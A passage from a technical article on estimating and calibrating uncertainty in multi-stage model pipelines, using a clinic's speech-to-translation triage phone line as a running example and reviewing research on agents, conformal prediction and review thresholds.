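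Twenty runs give a rough estimate of a label's share. The 95% margin of error on 12 out of 20 is about 21 percentage points either way, which makes no difference to this call but matters near the threshold. If a label's true share is 80%, there is about a one in five chance that at least 18 of the 20 runs will return it and the gate will accept the call.

Counting labels also ignores the classifier's own uncertainty. If all 20 runs produced the same text and the classifier gave "urgent" a probability of 0.55 each time, agreement would be 1.00. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.55 and needs no extra runs. In the fainting call, if the classifier always gives its chosen label 0.95, the average probability of "urgent" is (12 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.05) / 20 = 0.59. Neither agreement nor average probability is automatically calibrated, but either can be an input to a calibrated score.

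### When every sample contains the same mistake

Suppose all 20 sampled transcripts of the warfarin call contain the same ASR error, "harina" (flour). All 20 runs then return the wrong label, "routine", so agreement is 1.00 and the gate accepts it. Sampling measures how much the chain's outputs vary, and a mistake that occurs in every run adds no variation.

Drawing more samples helps only if the recogniser gives the correct word a reasonable probability. If that probability is 0.02, all 20 samples will miss the word in 67% of such calls. If one sample contains it, the other 19 runs still agree, giving a score of 0.95, which passes the gate. The gate escalates the call only if at least three runs contain the right word, which happens less than 1% of the time.

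Min and colleagues' data suggest that shared mistakes are common. The first transcript contained 92.0% of the words in the correct one, the five best together contained 94.3%, and the 20 best 95.5%. So more than half of the words missing from the first transcript were missing from all 20. Some of these may be harmless differences in spelling or format, but the rest seriously limit any method that relies on one recogniser's candidates.

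The clinic can measure this limit on its own calls. In the nurse's sample, 27 wrong labels began with a wrong transcript. The clinic would run the chain 20 times on each of these calls and count the runs that return the correct label. If fewer than three do, the agreement score would miss the error at a threshold of 0.90. The 15 wrong labels that began in the translation need the same test with sampled translations, because varying the transcript may not change the MT system's mistake. If the score misses many errors, adding transcripts from an unrelated recogniser is more likely to help than taking more samples from the same one.

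### Separating a stage's own uncertainty from what it inherits

Sampling can also show where the uncertainty in a result comes from. Let X be the output that one stage passes on and Y the output of a later stage. The law of total variance divides the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

The first term, the intrinsic part, is the average variance of the later stage's output when its input is fixed. The second, the propagated part, is how much the later stage's average output changes when its input changes.

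In the fainting call, let Y be 1 for "urgent" and 0 for "routine". The probability of "urgent" is 0.95 for 12 of the texts and 0.05 for the other 8.

| Part | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 0.95 × 0.05 | 0.0475 | 20% |
| Propagated | 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.05)² | 0.1944 | 80% |
| Total | 0.59 × 0.41 | 0.2419 | 100% |

Four fifths of the variance comes from the transcript, so a more decisive classifier would hardly reduce it. The phone line's gate uses the classifier's confidence on a single text, which reflects only the intrinsic part of the variance. For the warfarin call with 20 identical transcripts, the propagated part would be zero, because variance measures spread, not distance from the truth.

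#### Particle tracks

*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (Péron, Calafiura and colleagues, August 2025) applies this decomposition to a chain that reconstructs the paths of particles in a collider. One network, the filter, removes unlikely connections between the points where particles hit the detector. A second network scores the remaining connections, and a rule-based program joins them into tracks.

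Péron and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to make the outputs vary. This method runs a network many times, each time with a different random set of its units switched off. They measured the intrinsic part by running the second network 100 times on the same filtered connections. They measured the propagated part by running the filter 100 times and passing each result through an unchanged second network. Their text swaps the names of the two terms in the equation, but their procedure matches the definitions above. The two parts were roughly equal, so measuring the second network alone would have missed about half of the uncertainty in its scores.

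Even this approach leaves out some runs. The second network can't score a connection that the filter has removed, so Péron and colleagues calculated each connection's spread only from the runs that kept it.

They also ran the whole chain 100 times to see how much the final result varied. The chain reconstructed about 94% of particles, with a standard deviation across runs of only about 0.05%. They conclude that the chain is robust to uncertainty in its components. This is reasonable for the overall rate, but the rate covers tens of thousands of particles, so many individual tracks could change from run to run without affecting it much. A gate needs an estimate of how much each case varies.

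#### Medical images

*Propagation and Attribution of Uncertainty in Medical Imaging Pipelines* (Feiner, Menten and colleagues, 2023) examines individual cases in chains where one network reconstructs a magnetic resonance image from incomplete scanner data and a second interprets it. The first network outputs an average and a variance for each pixel. Feiner and colleagues drew 256 images from these values and ran the second network on each.

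One chain classified knees as left or right. When the scanner data were reduced by a factor of 4, about 16% of the uncertainty in the answer (measured as entropy) came from the reconstruction. At a factor of 64, this share rose to 25% and accuracy fell from 99.2% to 96.7%. In a second chain, which estimated brain volume, the reconstruction accounted for only 12% to 14% of the variance at every setting.

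These shares may be too low because Feiner and colleagues sampled each pixel independently, although reconstruction errors often affect whole regions of an image. Independent errors in neighbouring pixels tend to cancel out, so they disturb the second network less. Sampling each word of a transcript separately would cause the same problem, which is a good reason to sample whole transcripts.

The total uncertainty estimates were also too low. For brain volume, the chain's combined standard deviation was 64 to 70 ml, while its typical error was 79 to 84 ml. Feiner and colleagues describe calibration as an unresolved challenge, and their results show that accounting for uncertainty in both stages doesn't by itself calibrate a score.

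### Giving the next model the uncertainty as an input

A builder can avoid running later stages many times by training the next model to use the uncertainty. Each input value then comes with a score for how reliable it is. On the phone line, the MT system would receive each word with its confidence score, and could learn to rely more on the surrounding words when that score is low.

In *Uncertainty Propagation within Chained Models for Machine Learning Reconstruction of Neutrino-LAr Interactions*, Douglas, Mishra and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a chain that analyses particle showers in a neutrino detector. The stage they studied receives shower fragments. Its edge task is to decide whether two fragments belong to the same shower, and its node task is to identify the fragment that started the shower.

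Random noise was added to the measurements of each fragment, with a standard deviation of 10% to 30% of the true value. Fifty networks were then trained with the size of this noise as an input for every measurement, while 50 "blind" networks of the same design received a constant instead.

| Task | Accuracy, blind | Accuracy with uncertainty | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 84.6% | 86.4% | 12% |
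| Node | 92.3% | 92.8% | 6% |

The extra input clearly helped with edges but made little difference for nodes. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the node task is easier because the first fragment often has a recognisable cone shape. When they varied the noise, the extra input began to help with edges at around 5% to 15% noise but never helped much with nodes. It improved accuracy and made the scores more decisive, but calibration was about equally good without it.

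This is close to a best case, because the networks received the exact standard deviation of the noise. A recogniser's confidence indicates its errors much less reliably, and it would not alert the MT system to missing words.

#### Sending the score around a closed model

Many builders can't retrain their models because they buy them as a service. With a language model, they can write the confidence scores into the prompt instead. Jung and Choi's warnings about transcription errors didn't work, however, which is a reason to test this approach before relying on it.

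A safer option is to leave the model unchanged and pass the score directly to the gate. The clinic would store the ASR score with the call's identifier, run translation and classification as usual, and then give the gate both the ASR score and the classifier's confidence. It could do the same with a QE score for the translation. This works with any model that outputs a score.

The word scores the gate receives are less useful than a set of candidate transcripts, because a low score doesn't show whether an alternative transcript would change the label. Classifying the second-best transcript as well would show whether that one does. Otherwise, the clinic has to use labelled calls to learn how much weight to give each score.

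### Agents, whose steps are not fixed

A language-model agent chooses its next step, such as searching the web, opening a page or running a command. The number and order of steps vary between runs, which makes uncertainty harder to trace. An evaluator can measure the error rate of the phone line's second stage, but the second step of one agent run may have nothing in common with the second step of another. Uncertainty also comes from outside the model, and *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes the environment as a dominant source of it in such systems.

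Scores for single steps are a weak basis for judging a whole run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that a run can be miscalibrated even when every step is calibrated, because errors within a run are correlated. In their tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and pooling all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

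#### Adding up inherited uncertainty

In *UProp*, Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) applied the same distinction between intrinsic and inherited uncertainty to agents. For each task, they sampled ten complete runs. At every step of a run, they sampled ten possible actions, and the agent carried out one of them. The spread of the ten actions gives the step's intrinsic uncertainty. UProp estimates the step's inherited uncertainty from how much the sampled actions at earlier steps differed from the ones the agent carried out. This avoids exploring every alternative path, but it doesn't check whether a different earlier action would have changed the later ones. Long runs accumulate more inherited uncertainty simply because they have more steps, so UProp divides the total by a quantity that grows with the number of steps.

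On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.771 across five models. The best simpler method, which averaged the entropy of the steps over the same samples, reached 0.748. On questions that required several searches, UProp scored 0.628 and the simpler method 0.593. When Duan and colleagues removed the inherited part on the Linux tasks, UProp's average fell by about 0.05, to 0.718. UProp's lead of about 0.02 over the simpler method is a fairer measure of the benefit than this drop, because the reduced version did worse than plain averaging.

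#### Why early scores fail and late ones work

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked how early in a run a score can predict failure. They had five models answer difficult research questions from three test sets, with up to 80 tool calls per run and a stated confidence at every step. At the end of a run, the last stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the scores they tested had an AUROC above 0.60.

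They attribute this to how often agents change direction. On one of the web-search test sets, 87% of runs contained at least one detected change, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. Low confidence in a search that the agent later abandons does little to predict whether its final answer is correct. In coding tasks, where earlier commands constrain later ones, the AUROC at the halfway point was higher, between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models.

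Li and colleagues also used two of the models to compare the final confidence from a single run with agreement across eight complete runs. On both web-search test sets, all ten measures of agreement did worse than the single-run confidence. On a set of expert exam questions, some did better. For one model, the best measure scored 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the single-run confidence.

These results seem to contradict the phone line, where confidence at the end of the chain misses most inherited errors. The likely reason is that the agents kept their earlier searches and results in context, so the model could use them when it stated its final confidence. The phone line's classifier receives only the English text. A builder should therefore check what the last model receives before applying a result about agents to a fixed chain. Even in these agents, the score was useful mainly for ranking,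 because it was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.34 at the end of the runs.

#### Handing on candidates between agents

When one model passes its work to another, the second may not have access to the first model's evidence. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) studies this case. Its method passes on a set of candidate answers, each with a weight and a compressed copy of the first model's internal activity for that answer. A small trained network revises the weights as new evidence arrives. For open-ended questions, the set includes an "other" category, so the method can keep some probability for unlisted answers. The phone line's five rescaled transcripts leave no probability for any other transcript.

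Shi and colleagues tested LProp with two models on four sets of questions. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 and was the highest of the five methods in all eight settings, while UProp's ranged from 0.45 to 0.65. Part of this lead probably comes from training, since LProp learns from labelled examples for each setting and UProp does not. Changing only the information passed on is a better test of the idea. When they did this with one of the models, passing the internal activity corrected more wrong answers on all four sets than passing probabilities alone or a short text summary.

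The method needs access to a model's internal activity, so it can't be used with most commercial services. Builders who use these services can still pass candidate answers and their weights to the next stage.

### Computing cost

For a single phone call, the methods require these model runs:

| Method | ASR | MT | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five candidates, classified separately | 1 | 5 | 5 |
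| 20 sampled runs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Uncertainty as an input, after retraining | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stage scores sent to the gate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 20 ASR runs take less compute than the table suggests, because a typical recogniser can process the audio once and reuse the result for each sampled transcript. Feiner and colleagues similarly saved compute by running the reconstruction network only once and the second network 256 times.

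For agents, the computation required grows with the length of the run. With UProp's default settings, a ten-step task requires about 1,000 sampled actions (ten runs, ten steps and ten samples per step) instead of ten. LProp used 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average, although Shi and colleagues warn that running time and memory don't necessarily fall by the same proportion. Repeated runs can also have side effects, so an agent that sends messages or changes files needs an isolated copy of its environment for every sample.

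The clinic can reduce the computation that sampling requires without losing much. It can run the ordinary chain first and sample only the calls that the gate would accept. Because 150 of every 1,000 calls go to a nurse anyway, this takes 17,000 sampled runs instead of 20,000. The clinic can also stop sampling a call once three runs contradict the label, since agreement can then no longer reach 18 out of 20. If the MT system always gives the same translation for the same transcript, the clinic needs to translate and classify each distinct transcript only once. This saves the most computation on clear recordings, where many of the 20 transcripts will be identical.

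## Calibrating one score against the correctness of the whole chain

The gate compares one number with one threshold, so the builder has to combine the available stage scores, agreement between sampled runs and QE scores into a single score. That score is only useful if it reflects whether the final output is right for the original input.

### The basic recipe

For the phone line, the steps are:

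1. Run the deployed chain on a random sample of recordings, with the same models, prompts and settings that callers will meet.
2. Save every signal the gate could use, such as the ASR score, a QE score for the translation and the classifier's confidence.
3. Have the bilingual nurse label each call from the recording, and mark the chain's label right or wrong.
4. Divide the calls into five groups, keeping all calls from one patient together. Fit a simple model on four groups to predict from the signals whether the label is right, and use it to score the fifth. Repeat until every call has a score from a model that never saw it.
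5. Measure the calibration and discrimination of those scores, then fit the final model on all the calls.

Logistic regression is the usual choice for step 4. It multiplies each signal by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) fitted such a model to runs of language-model agents to predict whether the final answer was right. Its 48 inputs all came from the token probabilities of a whole run, for example the confidence of the first and last steps. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, the model's ECE was 0.102, compared with 0.424 for the average token probability of the last step. Temperature scaling alone reduced the last-step ECE to 0.139, so rescaling explains most of that difference. But rescaling left the AUROC at 0.61, while the fitted model reached 0.71. On a set of factual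 questions, logistic regression also did better than neural networks and other flexible models when each had only 100 to 400 runs to learn from.

The labels in step 3 have to be very accurate because errors are rare. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of the answers they checked. On the phone line, a judge that was wrong on 5% of calls would mislabel about 50 of the 1,000, while the chain makes only 77 real errors. The fitted model would then partly learn to predict the judge's mistakes.

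Step 5 needs both measures. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) shows this with coding agents. For one model on command-line tasks, a calibrated average of the token probabilities had an almost perfect ECE of 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.482, so it was no more useful for gating than a score that is the same for every case. Zhang and colleagues' features ranked runs better than the average token probability in all nine combinations of model and task, but their ECE was higher in five.

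A score fitted on one dataset may be poorly calibrated on another. When Zhang and colleagues trained their model on one set of factual questions and applied it to a similar set, its ECE was 0.070, slightly better than the 0.082 they got by training on the second set directly. But a model trained on multiple-choice exam questions had an ECE of 0.504 on a much harder open-ended exam, where direct training gave 0.031. The AUROC on that exam was about 0.64 with either training set, so the transferred model ranked answers about as well as the directly trained one, even though its scores were poorly calibrated. A clinic that borrows another clinic's score will probably need to recalibrate it before using any threshold.

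### Minimum, product or learned weights

Suppose a call has an ASR score of 0.95, a QE score of 0.90 and a classifier confidence of 0.98. The builder could take the lowest score, multiply the three, or fit weights to labelled calls. For the last option, let L(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), the log-odds of a score, and suppose that logistic regression on the nurse's sample gave:

L(p) = −1 + 0.2 L(s₁) + 0.6 L(s₂) + 0.5 L(s₃)

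| Rule | Combined score | Gate at 0.90 | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.90 | Accepts | The weakest stage alone decides the outcome |
| Product | 0.838 | Escalates | Stages fail independently, and any failure makes the label wrong |
| Learned weights | 0.945 | Accepts | New calls resemble the labelled ones |

Using the minimum or the product also assumes that each score is a calibrated probability, which a QE score is not. If all three scores were calibrated, the bounds on joint success given earlier imply that all three stages would succeed together on 83% to 90% of such calls, and the minimum is the top of that range. The label can still be right when a stage fails, so the learned score can be higher than the minimum.

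Only the learned rule takes into account which stage has the lower score. If the ASR score were 0.90 and the QE score 0.95, the minimum and the product would stay the same, but the learned score would rise to 0.959 because the regression gives the ASR score less weight. A plain average also treats the stages alike, and Le and colleagues found that giving their ASR and MT models equal weight could be worse than using the MT model alone. Averaging is even less suitable when high values of some signals are evidence for a class and high values of others are evidence against it. Sun and colleagues describe a feature of the second kind, which measured word overlap between two sentences. An average adds such a feature with the wrong sign, while a regression learns a negative weight for it.

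*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares fixed rules for turning the confidence an agent states at each step into one score. For a standard agent doing simulated household tasks, it reports an AUROC of 0.913 for the last step's confidence, 0.783 for the average and 0.667 for the minimum. The minimum had the best ECE (0.255, compared with 0.306 for the last step), probably because it lowers every score and the agent was overconfident. Choosing a rule by calibration alone would therefore have selected the one with the worst ranking. Like the research agents described earlier, these agents could see their previous steps, so the result may not hold for a fixed chain.

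### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee about errors that a fitted probability lacks. It gives a set of possible answers for each case and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. This rate is called the coverage, and the share of misses the builder allows is called α, so α is 0.05 for 95% coverage.

1. Take n calls with the nurse's labels that played no part in fitting the model.
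2. Give each call a score of 1 minus the probability that the chain assigns to the nurse's label. A high score means that the chain considered the right answer unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from low to high. Let q be the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new call, put every label with a probability of at least 1 − q into the set.

For example, with n = 99 and α = 0.10, q is the 90th-lowest score. If the new call comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right label. Ties can only raise this chance. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calls carries no information. It doesn't require a good model, but a poor one needs larger sets to get the same coverage.

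The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so coverage can fall below the target for a particular sample. With 1,000 calibration calls and a 90% target, the actual coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%.

On the nurse's 1,000 calls with α = 0.05, q is the 951st lowest score. The 42 calls that the present gate accepts with wrong labels all score at least 0.90, because the chain gave the right label a probability of 0.10 or less. So q falls just below those scores, at, say, 0.88. A label enters the set if its probability is at least 0.12, so calls with a confidence above 0.88 get one label and the rest get both. The clinic can accept the calls with one label and escalate those with two.

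The sets miss the right label on 49 of the 1,000 calls. A set with both labels can't miss, so all 49 are among the accepted calls. If the gate accepts 860 calls, its accepted error rate is 49 / 860 = 5.7%, although the coverage is 95%. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule for a robot that asks a person when its set contains more than one action. Its guarantee is for the success rate over all tasks, including those where the robot asks for help, and it assumes the person is right. The clinic should read its 95% the same way.

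Coverage is also an average over all callers. If 5% of calls are urgent, the sets could leave out "urgent" for every one of those calls and still have 95% coverage. The clinic can prevent this by computing a separate q from the urgent calls in the sample and using it to decide whether to include "urgent" in each set.

Reducing misses with a weak score still means escalating many more calls. With α = 0.02, q would be the 981st lowest score, and only 19 misses would remain. But the clinic would have to escalate roughly half of the calls it now accepts, as it would with a higher threshold.

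### Why three 90% guarantees do not give one for the chain

The procedure above treats the whole chain as one classifier and gives a single guarantee for the label. Builders often have a separate guarantee for each stage instead, because each supplier calibrated its own model. Suppose the ASR system, the MT system and the classifier each output sets with 90% coverage. By the bounds given earlier, all three sets may be right on as few as 70% of calls. Even the 90% coverage of a single stage may not hold in use. For example, if the supplier calibrated the MT system on correct transcripts, its guarantee does not cover faulty ones.

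The union bound corrects for the first problem. The chance that at least one stage misses is never more than the sum of the separate chances:

P(any stage misses) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃

To allow 10% missed cases in total across three stages, a builder can allow each stage 3.33%, which means 96.7% coverage per stage (the Bonferroni correction), or allow a difficult stage more and the others less. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the rule to guarantees that can fail if the calibration sample was unlucky, where the chances of failure also add up. For example, if three stages each miss at most 3% of cases, and each of these limits holds with 99% confidence, the combined limit is 9% with 97% confidence.

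The union bound holds however the misses are related, but it makes the sets larger than necessary when the stages miss the same calls. If all three stages missed exactly the same calls, their 96.7% guarantees would give 96.7% joint coverage when the builder asked for only 90%.

The second problem needs a different remedy, because a stage's guarantee must apply to the inputs it receives. *TRAQ* (2023) addresses this for a chain that retrieves a passage and then answers a question from it. Retrieval produces a set of passages that should include the correct one, within an error allowance. The answer stage has its own allowance, and its guarantee covers the answers it gives from the correct passage. If the chain tries every passage in the set, the sum of the two allowances limits the error in the final answer.

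In *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calibrate each stage on fresh cases that met the requirements of all earlier stages. The targets then multiply, so two stages at 90% give 81%, and three stages need about 96.5% each to reach 90%. That is only slightly lower than the 96.7% the union bound requires, but the method is less wasteful because each later target applies only to cases that have passed so far. In a simulated three-stage stock-ordering problem, joint coverage was 81.98% against a target of 81.82%, and costs were 5.5% lower than with the union bound.

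This method requires a new set of labelled cases at every stage. Reusing old cases can break the guarantee, because the cases that set an earlier threshold are no longer comparable to a new case. In Yang and colleagues' example with 40 cases and two stages that each aim to pass half, joint coverage is 24.4% when it should be at least 25%. The loss can be much larger if the builder also refits later scores on the reused cases.

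### When the modules have only their own data

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules*, measured how badly calibration of one module can mislead. They studied chains of two modules that output a number, for which conformal prediction gives an interval instead of a set. One chain was simulated. In the other, the first module estimated depth from photographs of rooms and the second used the depth maps to predict how much two views overlapped. With a target of 90%, they found:

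| What they calibrated | Simulated: coverage | Simulated: interval width | Rooms: coverage | Rooms: interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second module only, two methods | 74.6% and 71.1% | 0.78 and 0.74 | 27.5% and 19.6% | 0.33 and 0.30 |
| Whole chain, end-to-end data | 89.8% | 1.10 | 90.9% | 1.14 |
| Both modules, separate data | 99.7% | 2.01 | 99.6% | 1.50 |
| Both modules, separate data in clusters | 94.5% | 1.37 | 90.8% | 1.22 |

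One of the two methods in the first row adjusts for the different inputs that the second module receives in the chain. It still failed, because when the depth map is faulty, the correct answer for the map can differ from the correct answer for the rooms. In the same way, "routine" is the right answer for "I can breathe well" even though it is wrong for the patient.

The method in the third row is for builders who have no end-to-end data. For each case, let U be the change in the final output when the first module's real output replaces the correct one, and let W be the second module's error on correct input. The chain's error is at most U + W, by the triangle inequality. Measuring U is a form of oracle substitution and doesn't require knowing the right final answer. To cover 90% of cases, the method adds a high quantile of U to a high quantile of W, for instance the 95th percentile of each.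 It tries every way of dividing the 10% allowance between U and W and keeps the narrowest result.

The result is safe but wide, because it allows for U and W both being large at once. Grouping similar cases and computing a separate bound for each group made the intervals much narrower. But Gong and colleagues found that coverage fell below 90% when there were too many groups, because each group had too few cases.

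The same reasoning applies to labels. A label can be wrong only if the faulty text changed it or if the classifier would have been wrong even on the correct text, so the clinic can add the rates of these two events to get an upper limit on its error rate. It doesn't need this limit if it has the nurse's sample, because the end-to-end labels give the error rate directly.

### PASC and the largest stage score

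Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, proposed a way to get a joint guarantee without the waste of the union bound. Each stage k gets a score s_k, where a higher value means a worse fit, and all stages share one threshold q. The method rests on a simple equivalence:

s₁ ≤ q and s₂ ≤ q and s₃ ≤ q, exactly when max(s₁, s₂, s₃) ≤ q

Every stage score is at most q exactly when the largest one is. A builder can therefore calculate the largest stage score for each calibration case and apply ordinary conformal prediction to those numbers. The rank argument gives a chance of at least 1 − α that a new case's largest score, and therefore every stage score, is at most q. This holds however the stages depend on one another, because the largest score already reflects that dependence.

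Kotte tested this on a chain that finds names in news sentences, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and assigns it one of 18 types, such as person or organisation. With 1,000 calibration sentences, 500 test sentences and a target of 90%, the joint coverage was:

| Method | Reported joint coverage |
|---|---|
| Separate 90% guarantee for each stage | 86.5% |
| Union bound, equal shares | 93.4% |
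| Largest stage score | 96.4% |

The average set size was 1.083 for all three, so Kotte concludes that the largest-score method gets more coverage without larger sets. In a further test with artificial stages, the coverage of the separate guarantees fell to about 53% for six stages, as expected from 0.9⁶.

#### What "covered" means in the experiment

The equivalence and its proof are correct, but the experiment doesn't measure how often the correct outputs are covered. The theory computes each stage's score from the correct output, while the experiment computes it from the stage's own top prediction. The first stage's score is 1 minus the probability of the predicted tag for the least certain word, the second stage's score uses the top-ranked entry, and the third's uses the highest-scoring type. "Covered" therefore means that every stage was confident enough, and the 96.4% is an acceptance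 rate.

In the final stage of the breathing call, the classifier gave "routine" a probability of 0.97 and the right label, "urgent", a probability of 0.03. The score for the predicted label is therefore 0.03, so the call counts as covered, whereas the score for the right label is 0.97, which is almost certainly a miss. If only predicted labels are scored, a chain that was confidently wrong on every sentence could also report 96.4% coverage.

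Other results in the paper fit this reading. When Kotte split the test sentences into fifths by the first stage's score, the method covered all of the four most confident fifths and 82% of the least confident one, which averages to 96.4%. A cut-off on confidence would produce the same pattern. With the threshold set on news text, the method also covered 100% of both a set of tweets and a set of Wikipedia sentences. Kotte presents this as robustness, but for a gate it means accepting every case from an unfamiliar source.

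Coverage also fell short of the guarantee. With α = 0.20, it should be at least 80%, but it was 76.6%. Kotte suggests that the method suits smaller values of α better, but the theorem also covers larger ones. A more likely reason is that the calibration and test sentences differed. For the first stage alone, with a 90% target, coverage was 86.0% on the real split but averaged 90.2% across random reshuffles of the same sentences, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

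At α = 0.10, the reported coverage of 96.4% is too high. If no two scores are equal, average coverage can be at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 90.1% here. The reported figure was the same at α = 0.05 and in all five resamplings, so many sentences probably had tied scores. Coverage above the target is also a questionable advantage over the union bound, whose weakness is that it covers more than the builder asked for.

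#### Redoing it with the truth in the scores

Ren and colleagues had used the same reduction in 2023, but with scores that depend on the correct answer. For a robot that plans several steps, they took the lowest probability the model gave to the *correct* action at any step, which is equivalent to taking the largest value of 1 minus that probability. They calibrated each step assuming the earlier steps were correct. This is reasonable for their robot because a person resolves every unclear step before the robot continues.

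Nobody corrects the transcript halfway through a phone call, so the clinic would have to keep several possibilities open:

1. For each calibration call, get a list of candidate transcripts and record 1 minus the probability of the correct one. Do the same for the MT system on the correct transcript and for the classifier on the correct translation. If the correct output isn't on the list, the score is 1.
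2. Take the largest of the three scores for each call, and find q from these numbers as before.
3. For a new call, keep every transcript with a probability of at least 1 − q. Translate each of them, keep the translations that pass the same test, and classify those. Keep every label that passes.
4. Accept the call if exactly one label is left, and escalate it otherwise.

With α = 0.10, the correct transcript, translation and label are all kept on at least 90% of calls, so the final set contains the right label at least that often. In the breathing call, the correct transcript had a probability of 0.4 and a score of 0.6. If q were 0.7, both transcripts would be kept and lead to different labels, so the gate would escalate the call, which it now accepts at 0.97.

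Step 1 is difficult with free text because a sentence can have many good translations. The clinic could group candidates with the same meaning and add up their probabilities. Ren and colleagues solve a similar problem by having the language model list four possible actions and adding a fifth option for anything not listed. The method also depends on the candidate lists containing the correct output. If it were missing on more than 10% of calls, q would be 1, the method would keep every candidate, and the gate would escalate nearly every call.

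If the clinic needs a guarantee only for the label, treating the chain as one classifier is easier because it requires only the nurse's label for each call. The stage-by-stage version is worth the extra work if the English text also goes into the patient's record, because then a wrong translation does harm even when the label is right.

### Calibrating what the system returns

A well-calibrated score can also become overconfident when a chain uses it to choose among its own outputs. In *StartLux-Decision* (October 2026), Zhuang, Su and colleagues tested this with a model that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. When they checked answers one at a time, 92% of those with a confidence of 80% to 90% were right, so the model was slightly underconfident. They then had it score 32 answers to each question and return the highest-scoring one. Only 78% of the returned answers in the same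 confidence range were right.

The model had not changed, but choosing the highest of 32 scores favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose every candidate answer to a hard question is wrong, and each has an independent 2% chance of scoring above 0.80. The highest of 32 scores will then exceed 0.80 about 48% of the time (1 − 0.98³²).

The losing candidates' scores also contain information that the winner's score leaves out. Among answers with a confidence of 80% to 90%, Zhuang and colleagues found that 98.3% were right when the other candidates for the same question scored high on average, but only 75.6% were right when they scored low.

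Zhuang and colleagues set thresholds for an error rate of at most 5% in 67 pairings of an answering model with a scoring model, with 16 candidate answers per question. The error rate exceeded 5% in 44 pairings when the thresholds were based on individual answers, and in none when they were based on the returned answers.

Calibration must therefore use the outputs the deployed system returns after every selection, retry and reroute. For example, if the phone line classified five candidate transcripts and kept the most confident label, a calibration curve built from single transcripts would no longer apply.

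The repair uses the same basic method, but its signals also describe the selection step. Zhuang and colleagues ran the full system on labelled questions and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the returned answer was correct, using the selected answer's confidence, the average score of all candidates and the number of candidates. They then adjusted the result with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. For systems that send uncertain cases to a slower process, they fitted separate curves for different levels of initial confidence. Across 184 settings, confidence had ranged from 11.7 points below accuracy to 20.5 points above it. After calibration, it ranged from 2.7 points below to 2.1 points above.

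Cases that take different routes also need separate checks. Suppose the phone line sends noisy recordings to a second recogniser. If 90% of accepted calls take the normal route, with an error rate of 4%, and 10% go through the second recogniser, with an error rate of 14%, the overall error rate is 5%. A clinic that checked only the overall rate would miss that about one in seven accepted noisy calls is mislabelled. In some of Zhuang and colleagues' tests, no threshold could meet the target on the slower route, so the system accepted nothing from it.

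Their correction was less accurate on datasets that weren't used to fit the curves, where confidence was still up to 6.1 points too high. On the phone line, an error of that size would mean that labels with a stated 98% chance of being right were right only about 92% of the time, which is no better than the chain's accuracy without a gate.

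## Choosing the threshold, the place of the gate and what the reviewer sees

To choose a threshold for a calibrated score, the clinic has to decide how much of a nurse's time is worth spending to avoid a wrong label.

### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that a call's label is wrong, r the cost of a review and C the cost of acting on a wrong label. If the gate accepts the call, the expected cost is pC. If it escalates the call and the nurse always finds the right label, the cost is r. Escalation is therefore cheaper when:

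p > r / C

If a review costs 2 and a wrong label costs 100, the limit is 2%, so the gate should escalate every call whose label is less than 98% likely to be right. With a calibrated score, the phone line's threshold of 0.90 would make sense only if a wrong label cost 20.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for errors with different costs, which a clinic needs. If missing an urgent call cost 400 and a false "urgent" label cost 10, the limit would be 0.5% for calls labelled routine and 20% for calls labelled urgent. The calculations below keep the single cost of 100.

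Nurses also make mistakes. If they correct a share q of the wrong labels they review, escalation costs r + (1 − q)pC, and the rule becomes:

p > r / (qC)

With q = 0.8, the limit rises from 2% to 2.5%, because each review prevents less harm. If the nurses also changed 1% of correct labels to wrong ones, the limit would rise to 3.7%.

Published values of q vary widely with the task. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, professional transcriptionists cut the error rate of dictated notes from 7.4% to 0.4%, a reduction of about 95%. For speech recognition in general, *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites studies in which manual correction removed 30% to 50% of errors. Across that range, the clinic's limit would run from 2.1% to 6.7%. Raka, Van Deusen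 and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, note that studies of AI-written medical notes have measured time saved, not whether clinicians catch the errors. The clinic should therefore measure its own q, for example by adding calls with known labels to the nurses' queue.

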